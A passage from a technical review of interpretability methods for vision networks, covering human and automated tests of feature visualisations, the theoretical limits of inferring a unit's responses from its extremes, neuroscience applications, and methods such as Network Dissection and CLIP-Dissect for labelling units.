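Fel and colleagues repeated the covering task with 174 people, using output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Synthetic images made with MACO helped people significantly more than seeing no images, but those made with an older method did not. The older method may therefore explain part of the poor results for synthetic images. But the experiment had no condition with natural exemplars, so it does not show whether the newer images are better than photographs.

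### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

All of the evidence on inner units so far came from InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with two whole photographs on nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

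The researchers found that larger networks were no easier to understand. There was some reason to expect they would be, because a network with more units might be able to give each pattern its own unit. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With exemplars, people scored around 80% on every network, and no network was easier than InceptionV1.

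Exemplars also helped people more than synthetic images did on all nine networks. Synthetic images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, which fits the idea that adversarial patterns partly spoil these images. Exemplars were still far more helpful for the resistant network.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. They kept the same reference images but used less extreme test photographs. When the photograph that activated the unit more came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, scores with synthetic images fell close to chance. Scores with exemplars also dropped sharply, and fell further when the photographs came from the 95th percentile.

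Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate groups in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes it less likely that photographs at the 99th percentile excite a unit for a different reason from those at the top, a difference that would make the harder task unfair. However, two patterns can produce overlapping activations without leaving two visible peaks.

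### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduced a program that does the same task.

The program relies on DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look that its makers had tuned to human judgements. For each test photograph *q*, it computes the average similarity to the strongly exciting references, *E*⁺, and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly exciting ones, *E*⁻:

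*d*(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

Suppose the photograph that really excites the unit has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, so that *d* = 0.3. The other photograph has 0.4 and 0.5, so that *d* = −0.1. The first value is larger, and the program makes the right choice. To express how clear the choice was, it converts the difference into a probability:

*p* = σ(α[*d*(*q*⁺) − *d*(*q*⁻)])

Here *q*⁺ is the strongly exciting photograph, *q*⁻ is the weakly exciting one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set the constant α using human scores for 5% of the units. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of photographs.

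Across the units that people had already judged, the correlation between human and machine scores was 0.80. Random variation in the human scores would have limited even a perfect program to about 0.82. The researchers also picked untested units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 with the highest and lowest machine scores and had 236 people judge them. As predicted, people did better than usual on the first group and worse than usual on the second.

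An earlier paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), used an older similarity measure, which matched people's choices best in the early layers of ResNet50.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the new score to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). Most of the variation between networks seemed to come from their least predictable units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in almost every network.

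Other measures give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces a score for how easily people can see a common theme in a unit's exemplars, and checks its measures against user studies. Vision transformers usually scored lower, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Whether more accurate networks have units that are harder to understand therefore seems to depend on the measure.

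### Right answers by elimination

The images that excite a unit least can be enough to reveal the correct answer. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that participants could solve by noticing that the unit was not about monkeys, without knowing what it was about.

Two years later, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on units of ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units of a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

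The true baseline is therefore above 50%, and it differs between networks. In the nine-network study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and more than 26 points above the baseline for ViT-B/32, which reverses the networks' order. Small differences between networks are therefore hard to trust. The machine score probably has the same problem, because a match between the weakly exciting photograph and the weakly exciting references raises the score.

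Elimination may also have given exemplars an advantage over synthetic images, since a photograph of a monkey is easier to match with other monkeys than with a synthetic pattern. It cannot explain the whole advantage, because Borowski and colleagues also ran trials without weakly exciting references, and participants still did better with exemplars.

In the same 2026 work, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that had no wrong photograph to rule out. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a pattern was present. In the other, they described the pattern in their own words. The researchers used both tasks to study directions in the last layer of each of six vision transformers, instead of single units, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

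On the clicking task, where guessing would score 50, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, and DINOv2, a widely used network trained without labels, scored 71. Yet people were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's patterns than of any other network's, even though those descriptions agreed least with one another. Viewers' confidence that they understand a picture is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

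### Whether the tests are fair to synthetic images

Defenders of synthetic images reply that researchers meant them to be used alongside exemplars, so comparing the two is the wrong test. *Feature Visualization* does use both, for example with its fur detector. But the covering experiment included a mixed condition, which gave no improvement over either kind of image alone. This is evidence against a benefit for the typical unit. Synthetic images could still help with the occasional unit whose exemplars are ambiguous, because that benefit would barely change an average over randomly chosen units. A better test would use units whose exemplars support two hypotheses, and measure whether synthetic images help people choose the right one.

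The test images are photographs from the same collection as the exemplars, so participants can match them by overall appearance. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that people mainly want to know how networks behave on natural images, and that synthetic images should help with natural images too if they really show more precisely what a unit responds to.

The first part of this answer is reasonable for someone who wants to predict a network's everyday behaviour. It is weaker for someone who wants to know which feature of a bird the unit responds to, since several hypotheses would predict the same choice. The exemplars lost their lead in the covering task, where both test images come from the same photograph and overall resemblance helps little. This is what one would expect if part of the original lead came from matching whole scenes, but the two experiments differed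 in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. The synthetic images did not outperform the exemplars in the covering task either, so the objection is stronger as an explanation of why they did worse in the first experiment than as an argument for using them.

A third possibility is that both kinds of image do badly because single units are the wrong thing to explain. If a unit responds to several unrelated patterns, even perfect images of what excites it will confuse people. Colin and colleagues (2024) tested this with 481 participants, comparing single units with directions in the same layer.

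For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that excited it most and arranged the layer's activations in a table *A*, with a column for every unit. They then looked for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product comes close to the original:

*A* ≈ *ZD*ᵀ

Each of the ten columns of *D* holds the weights of one direction. *Z* records how much of each direction is present in each image. The researchers kept the direction that was most often strongest across the 300 photographs and found new exemplars for it. In the second and third experiments, they also tried to prevent participants from answering by elimination by choosing weakly exciting references from the same kinds of scene as the strongly exciting ones.

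| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched scenes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched scenes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People predicted the responses of directions better than those of units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The researchers say they only partly succeeded in matching the scenes, so people probably still reached some answers by elimination. The gain may also depend on how the directions are found. In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel ran their program on directions from sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions. These directions scored no better than the original units.

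Even at face value, these results show that single units are partly predictable. With photographs from the extremes of a unit's response range, people predict its response correctly about three-quarters of the time.

### Predicting a response without knowing its effect

All these tasks concern the connections that lead into a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues use "causal understanding" to mean knowing what in the image causes the activation. The term does not cover its effects on later layers. Units A and B from the earlier zebra example, which differ only in their outgoing weights, would therefore produce the same results in all these experiments.

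The comparison of units and directions gives some evidence that how well people can predict a response is a poor guide to how much that response matters to the network's output. Before testing people, Colin and colleagues estimated how much each unit and each direction contributed to ResNet50's class scores by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score. They found no significant difference between the two groups, yet people were about 9 points better at predicting the directions.

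Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed a ResNet-50 through its training and found that its units scored above chance even before training began, when the network could not classify anything. This was apparently because many of the units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined over the remaining 99 passes while the network became steadily better at its task. The researchers suspect that simple detectors for colours and shapes form first and are gradually replaced by more complex ones, which are harder for people to recognise.

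## Whether extreme images tell us about ordinary responses

Synthetic images and natural exemplars come from the top of a unit's range, but most photographs excite a given unit only weakly or moderately. In the nine-network study, the accuracy of people who had seen synthetic images fell close to chance once the test photographs were slightly less extreme. The images may have been poor, or there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from extremes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated both possibilities without human participants in *Don't trust your eyes*. They measured whether a network processes synthetic images the same way it processes photographs, and they proved a theorem about how much one can infer about the rest of a function from its extremes.

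### Comparing activations layer by layer

The measurement uses the class units of InceptionV1 because researchers already know what each should respond to. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat, such as units that respond to paws.

Geirhos and colleagues picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and made 10 synthetic images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each pair of images, they took all the activations in a layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations for each image and compares the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For each layer they needed three averages:

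- *r*(same), for two photographs of the same class
- *r*(different), for two photographs of different classes
- *r*(synthetic), for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class

They then put the third average on a scale set by the other two:

score = [*r*(synthetic) − *r*(different)] / [*r*(same) − *r*(different)]

With made-up averages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, the score is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

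The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a synthetic cat produced activations no closer to those for a real cat than a pizza or an aeroplane did. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A low score in the earliest layers is not very worrying, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. The middle layers matter more, because their units are supposed to respond to complex patterns and parts of objects.

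Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, using photographs from NINCO, whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, activations were much more similar between two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object than between a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of its class. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore not enough to explain the result, although synthetic images may be much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO is.

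Differences in layout may explain some of the low correlation. The correlation compares activations position by position, and the first layer alone has 802,816 activations. A synthetic image with cats' ears scattered across it could excite the right units in the wrong places and still get a low score. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but they often have the main object near the middle. Comparing each unit's strongest activation, wherever it occurs, would help to separate the two explanations.

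The check covers ten output units of one network and one way of making images. Geirhos and colleagues say other networks might give different results. They also suggest the different processing could explain why people predicted activations better from natural exemplars than from synthetic images. That is possible, but the experiments with people mostly used units inside the network, and the check covers only output units.

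A high score would not prove that a synthetic image isolates what excites the unit, either. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but mislead the viewer into thinking the unit responds to the cow. Natural exemplars pass almost automatically because they are photographs. VITAL's images imitate the activations of photographs, so they would probably also score well, whether or not they isolate what excites the unit.

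### What the two extremes guarantee

The theorem concerns an ideal version of the method. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation on image *x*, with pixel values and activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that someone knows four things exactly:

- *x*(min), the image that excites the unit least
- *x*(max), the image that excites it most
- *f*(min) and *f*(max), the activations on those two images

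Suppose we know which image produces a filter's largest response. Activation maximisation doesn't normally guarantee this, since it may miss that image. The task is then to predict the filter's response *f*(*x*) to every other image *x*.

Always predicting the value halfway between *f*(min) and *f*(max) keeps the error to at most [*f*(max) − *f*(min)]/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks, and for several simpler kinds of function, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any strategy and any function *f*, there is another function of the same kind that has the same four values, but for which the strategy is wrong by at least that much on some image.

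An image with a single pixel is enough to see why. Let *x* be the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and compare two units with activations *x*¹⁰ and *x*⁰·¹:

| Brightness *x* | *x*¹⁰ | *x*⁰·¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum activation of 0 for a black pixel and their maximum of 1 for a white pixel, so a researcher who sees only these extremes cannot tell them apart. At a brightness of 0.5, the activations are about 0.001 and 0.93. If the researcher predicts the same value for both units, the prediction is wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them. The first unit's activation stays close to 0 until the pixel is almost white, while the second is strongly active at all but the darkest brightness levels.

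The proof uses the same idea with straight lines. One function stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs, then climbs to its maximum. The other climbs to its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. The two functions differ by their whole range at the halfway point, so a prediction close to one is far from the other.

Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

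| What someone knows about *f* | Do the extremes guarantee an accurate prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to fit data | No |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It is convex, so it never bends downwards | No, though the unavoidable error may be half as large |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No, but if the rate is low enough they may show which extreme *f*(*x*) is closer to |
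| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

Geirhos and colleagues also considered the easier question of whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The answers are the same as for the harder question, except when the rate of change is known and low.

It may seem odd that a weighted sum of several inputs fails, since it is so simple. Take an image with two pixels, *x*₁ on the left and *x*₂ on the right, and two units:

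*f* = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1(1 − *x*₂)
*g* = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9(1 − *x*₂)

*f* and *g* both reach 1 when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and 0 when the colours are reversed. Judged only by these extremes, they look like the same edge detector. But when both pixels are white, *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1, because *f* depends mainly on the left pixel and *g* on the right.

The limit on pixel values hides the difference here because it pushes each pixel to fully black or fully white, whatever the size of its weight. Geirhos and colleagues point out that without this limit, the best image would be proportional to the weights, and that adding a regulariser could make prediction reliable again. This fits the earlier example of a first-layer filter, whose synthetic image comes to look like the filter.

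The theorem shows that a strategy must fail for some function, but not how often it fails for the units that training produces. People may therefore still predict responses better than chance. A viewer can predict a real unit's responses correctly even if the same prediction would be wrong for a hypothetical unit with the same extremes, and training may seldom produce that hypothetical unit.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. This is a fair answer to the objection that the theorem depends on bizarre functions, but it does not show how common such units are. They regard that as an open question, and answering it would take a much better understanding of what networks learn from realistic data.

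They did find evidence, which they call very preliminary, that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started optimisation from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction in the first steps. People had scored better on units with smaller changes (correlation −0.36), but their scores had no clear relation to a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line.

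Researchers can go beyond the four values by running ordinary photographs through the network and recording the activations, which would distinguish *x*¹⁰ from *x*⁰·¹. Collecting more exemplars from the top of the range is less useful, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ a short distance away. A claim about a unit's ordinary responses therefore needs images from the middle of its range.

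Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using synthetic images to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They advise combining the images with other evidence, such as natural exemplars. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary photographs barely changes.

### Synthetic images shown to real neurons

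Neuroscientists have used activation maximisation on living brains, and the results seem more encouraging. They cannot compute a gradient through a brain, so they train an artificial network to predict how a neuron responds to images. They then make an image that excites this model and show it to the animal.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, synthesised images to control neural activity in V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system. The images pushed activity at chosen recording sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also controlled several sites partly independently, though imperfectly, even when those sites responded to overlapping parts of the image.

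In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) studied V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, in five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 different photographs for half a second each and recorded over 2,000 neurons. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network on the responses and made synthetic images for 150 neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well. Over the following days, they matched the images' brightness and contrast and showed them to the same mice.

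The usual view was that V1 neurons respond best to a patch of blurred stripes, called a Gabor pattern. Many of the synthetic images instead had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Walker and colleagues compared these images with several alternatives:

| Alternative image | Neurons that responded more to the synthetic image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model (five mice) | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
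| Best Gabor pattern (one mouse) | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new natural patches (one mouse) | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph containing that patch (one mouse) | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The average correlation between predicted and observed responses to the synthetic images was 0.68. This test was demanding because a network trained on photographs might have been badly wrong about images so unlike them. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* reports a similar test on 55 neurons in a monkey. The model predicted responses to synthetic and specially selected images about as accurately as responses to ordinary photographs, with a correlation of 0.61 in both cases. Reviewers noted that researchers who build such models often skip this test on the same living neurons.

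These experiments confirm that the images excite the neurons and that the models make useful predictions far from their training data. For a unit in an artificial network, confirming the excitation requires no experiment, because the procedure computes the activation from the network itself. The theorem already assumes that researchers have found a very exciting image, so the results do not answer the objection that an extreme image may reveal little about ordinary responses.

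The mouse results provide some evidence that the extremes and ordinary images are related. Walker and colleagues searched only 5,000 photographs, yet the best natural patches looked very similar to the synthetic images, so the patterns must be fairly common in natural scenes. But strong responses were rare. According to the models, only 1.6% of natural patches produced more than half the response to the synthetic image, and only 0.04% more than three quarters.

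Researchers have since applied similar methods to the human brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used features from many layers of the image classifier Inception V3 to predict brain activity measured with fMRI. They then made images to activate each of five visual regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Images based on four people's data also worked on four other people, with significant differences in three regions.

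Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a newer model of the human brain. Their images for a face-selective region contained eyes, noses and mouths, and their still images for a motion-selective region contained streaks like motion blur. This suggests that the model has learned some of the known organisation of the visual system. One image for the face region had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret this as an adversarial effect, in which optimisation finds patterns that produce higher predicted responses than anything natural. They did not test the images on people, so nobody knows whether the real region would also respond four times as strongly.

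### Between the most and least exciting images

Walker and colleagues also found support for Geirhos and colleagues' concern when they used each neuron's synthetic image as a linear filter. The predicted response to a photograph then depended on how well the photograph matched the image. They did the same with the linear model's pattern, which predicted ordinary responses better even though the synthetic image usually excited the neuron more. The most exciting image was therefore not the best simple summary of the neuron's behaviour. The full convolutional network predicted responses better than the linear model, but it is much harder to interpret than a single picture.

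A strong response to an image also does not show which changes to that image matter. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes sets of varied images that all excite a V1 neuron strongly. As a control, the researchers altered the neuron's best image in random directions. These control images were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were, but in living mice they produced only 55% of the response to the varied images. A neuron can evidently keep responding strongly after some large changes to an image and respond much less after some smaller ones.

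*Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022) found that even the retina has some neurons for which the small change that would most increase the response varies systematically from one natural image to another. A brighter spot might increase the response in one scene, while a darker spot might do so in another. The researchers concluded that a single most exciting image cannot summarise how such a neuron processes natural scenes.

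The least exciting images can show some of what the most exciting ones leave out about a neuron's responses. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaque monkeys, all with responses that their models predicted well. They used the models to estimate each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and also made synthetic images that raised or lowered the response as far as possible.

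Some of the neurons responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. Others were active even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen, and photographs could raise or lower their activity. Using DreamSim, the image-similarity measure that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had used to replace human participants, Karantzas and colleagues found consistent patterns among both the most and the least exciting photographs for these neurons. One visual feature raised a neuron's activity and a different one suppressed it.

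Between the two extremes, activity rose roughly in a straight line as photographs became less like the suppressing feature and more like the exciting one. If that holds for a neuron, we can infer a good deal about its ordinary responses from its two extremes. Such a neuron behaves approximately like a weighted sum of one input, which is one of the few cases where the theorem guarantees prediction. However, Karantzas and colleagues could discover the straight line only by examining the responses in between, most of which were predictions from a model. They also caution that differences in effective contrast may explain some of the suppression.

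In a convolutional network, many very different images can tie for a unit's lowest activation, because the ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. To find patterns that suppress the unit, researchers have to look at the sum before the ReLU. That sum describes the unit's selectivity more fully, but when it is negative, later layers receive only zero.

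## Labelling units and testing layers with annotated images

With synthetic images and natural exemplars, a viewer has to name what each unit responds to. This is slow for a network with thousands of units, and it doesn't measure how well the name fits. If someone has already marked what each part of an image shows, a program can compare those marks with a unit's activations and pick the best-fitting name. Annotated images can also show whether a layer as a whole holds information, such as an object's shape, when no single unit does.

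### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with Broden, a dataset they assembled from several annotated collections. Most of its annotations mark objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and a program gave every pixel one of 11 colour names. One pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images. The dataset covers 1,197 concepts.

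For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. This is its threshold.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotations, filling in values between the original positions.
4. Mark the region where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
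5. For each concept, compare the marked regions with the annotated ones across the dataset.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union:

score = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose a unit's region covers 200 pixels, a concept covers 300, and they share 100. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the score is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the highest-scoring one.

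This cut-off is low. With regions of the same sizes, 20 shared pixels would be enough (20/480 ≈ 0.042), although 90% of the unit's region would lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found some detectors, for buses and aeroplanes, that scored far above the cut-off, at more than 0.25.

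### How many units get a good label

Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels on a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They started with short descriptions people had written for each unit, and kept the units whose description other people accepted. For each of these units, raters then saw 15 image patches that strongly activated it and judged whether the Network Dissection label fitted most of them.

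| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Method's labels accepted | Human descriptions accepted by a second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

About 138 of the 256 units in the last of these layers had good labels. In the first layer, only about 21 of 96 did, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Colours and textures dominated the labels in the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

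The researchers compared networks by counting the different concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several objects. Networks trained without human labels developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors.

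GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, ranks fourth of five here by number of distinct concepts, yet it had the highest average machine score in Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's comparison of 835 networks. Having more units tends to raise a layer's count of distinct concepts, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but not its average score. When they widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts had detectors, but the network classified scenes about as accurately as before. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

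### What a label can miss

Network Dissection can only give units labels that are in its dataset, Broden. Zhou and colleagues mention a unit that detects the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools might also get no label, because its activation covers too little of the area marked "chair". A missing label is therefore only weak evidence that a unit has no clear meaning.

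The label also depends on the threshold and describes only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses. Zhou and colleagues found one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both units was the colour brown. The labels from both thresholds are valid, and a researcher would need both to know what either unit does on ordinary images.

A correct label can be rejected if the concept covers too much of the dataset. The threshold leaves a unit active over about 0.5% of the dataset's area. If black covered 20% of the dataset's area, even a unit that responded only to black pixels could score no more than 0.5/20 = 0.025, which is below the cut-off. This may be one reason more units get colour labels when the threshold is looser.

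Pixel-by-pixel annotations help with one problem of natural exemplars by showing whether a unit's active region falls on a cow or on the grass around it. They cannot separate concepts that share the same pixels, such as a zebra and its stripes. Network Dissection labelled one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines".

### From a fixed list to free descriptions

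Later methods don't need a dataset with outlines. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a phrase about the image regions that activate a unit most strongly. MILAN was trained on descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit.

MILAN looks for a description *d* that people would be likely to give for a unit's regions, *E*, but unlikely to give for units in general:

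score(*d*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

The researchers set λ to 0.2. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 for units in general, while "dog ears" has probabilities of 0.15 and 0.001. Using natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.15 and "dog ears" scores −0.52, so the program chooses "dog ears", even though people would answer "animals" more often.

On a ResNet that MILAN had not seen during training, its descriptions agreed more closely with human descriptions than Network Dissection's did, scoring 0.35 against 0.25. MILAN can also describe combinations that have no single word, such as grass near animals. Its mistakes include describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, and describing the surroundings instead of the region that excites the unit.

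*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without needing descriptions of them. It used CLIP to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph in a collection. It also recorded a unit's average activation on each photograph, then chose the word whose pattern of fits was most like the unit's activations. The comparison gives most weight to photographs that activate the unit strongly. A simpler similarity measure worked badly, probably because it gave too much weight to the many photographs that barely activate the unit.

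Output units provide a fair test, because each has a known class name. Oikarinen and Weng gave both methods the same list of concepts and tested them on 267 output units of a scene classifier. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of them and Network Dissection for 44%. Inner units have no known correct label, but the researchers judged CLIP-Dissect's label to be a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen ones. CLIP-Dissect loses the benefit of outlines, because CLIP matches words to whole photographs. If cows and grass usually appear together, both words will fit nearly the same pictures.

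*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* labels units and also estimates how much each one contributes to particular outputs. To label a unit, SemanticLens crops its exemplars to the parts that mattered most for its activation, averages the crops' embeddings in a model such as CLIP, and finds the text with the closest embedding. If no text is closer than an empty one, the unit gets no label. SemanticLens then uses an attribution method to estimate the unit's contribution.

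In a ResNet50, the researchers found more than a hundred units related to dogs. They also found units that matched none of the expected concepts but contributed to the score for "ox". The exemplars showed that these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. So a unit without a label can still affect the network's output.

### Which scores can detect a bad label

Researchers usually present a labelling method with a test on which it does well, and the tests differ. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 of these evaluations into a common framework. Each computes a score from two lists that cover the same images. List *a* holds the unit's activations, and list *c* records whether the label fits each image. The evaluations differ mainly in the score, the images, who or what decides whether a label fits, and whether the lists cover whole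 images or single pixels.

Their example uses six photographs of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet". In their terms, recall is the share of photographs activating the unit that fit the label, and precision is the share of photographs fitting the label that activate the unit.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
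|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall gives the label "animal" the same score as "pet", though "animal" is too broad, and precision does the same for "dog", which is too narrow. Intersection over union penalises both errors, so it is the only one of the three measures that picks out "pet" as the right label.

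The researchers turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with a correct label and randomly deletes about half of its positive entries in *c*, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds positive entries until there are about twice as many, as if the label were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers required the score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

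Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and two others that combine precision and recall. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, and precision fell for only 46% of real units in the missing labels test. Plain accuracy did badly on both. Two versions of AUC, which measures how well one list separates the high and low entries of the other, each failed one test, as did the difference between a unit's average activation on images with and without the concept.

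Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 photographs and its label applies to exactly those 10. If the label is then wrongly applied to 10 more, intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy only drops from 100% to 99.9%, because accuracy also includes the 9,980 photographs where the unit is inactive and the label doesn't apply.

Network Dissection's overlap score passes both checks, but its human test, which asks people whether a label fits the patches that most excite a unit, measures something close to recall. The 71% acceptance rate shows that the labels usually fit a unit's strongest responses, but not that they are narrow enough. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, so the researchers also ran a test on units with known meanings, where correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

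### What later evaluations found

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, then used correlation in a study with people. Having three people judge one label on every photograph in the dataset would have cost about $600. They instead chose the 90 photographs likely to matter most for each label and corrected the result for this selection, so 1,000 labels cost $720 in total.

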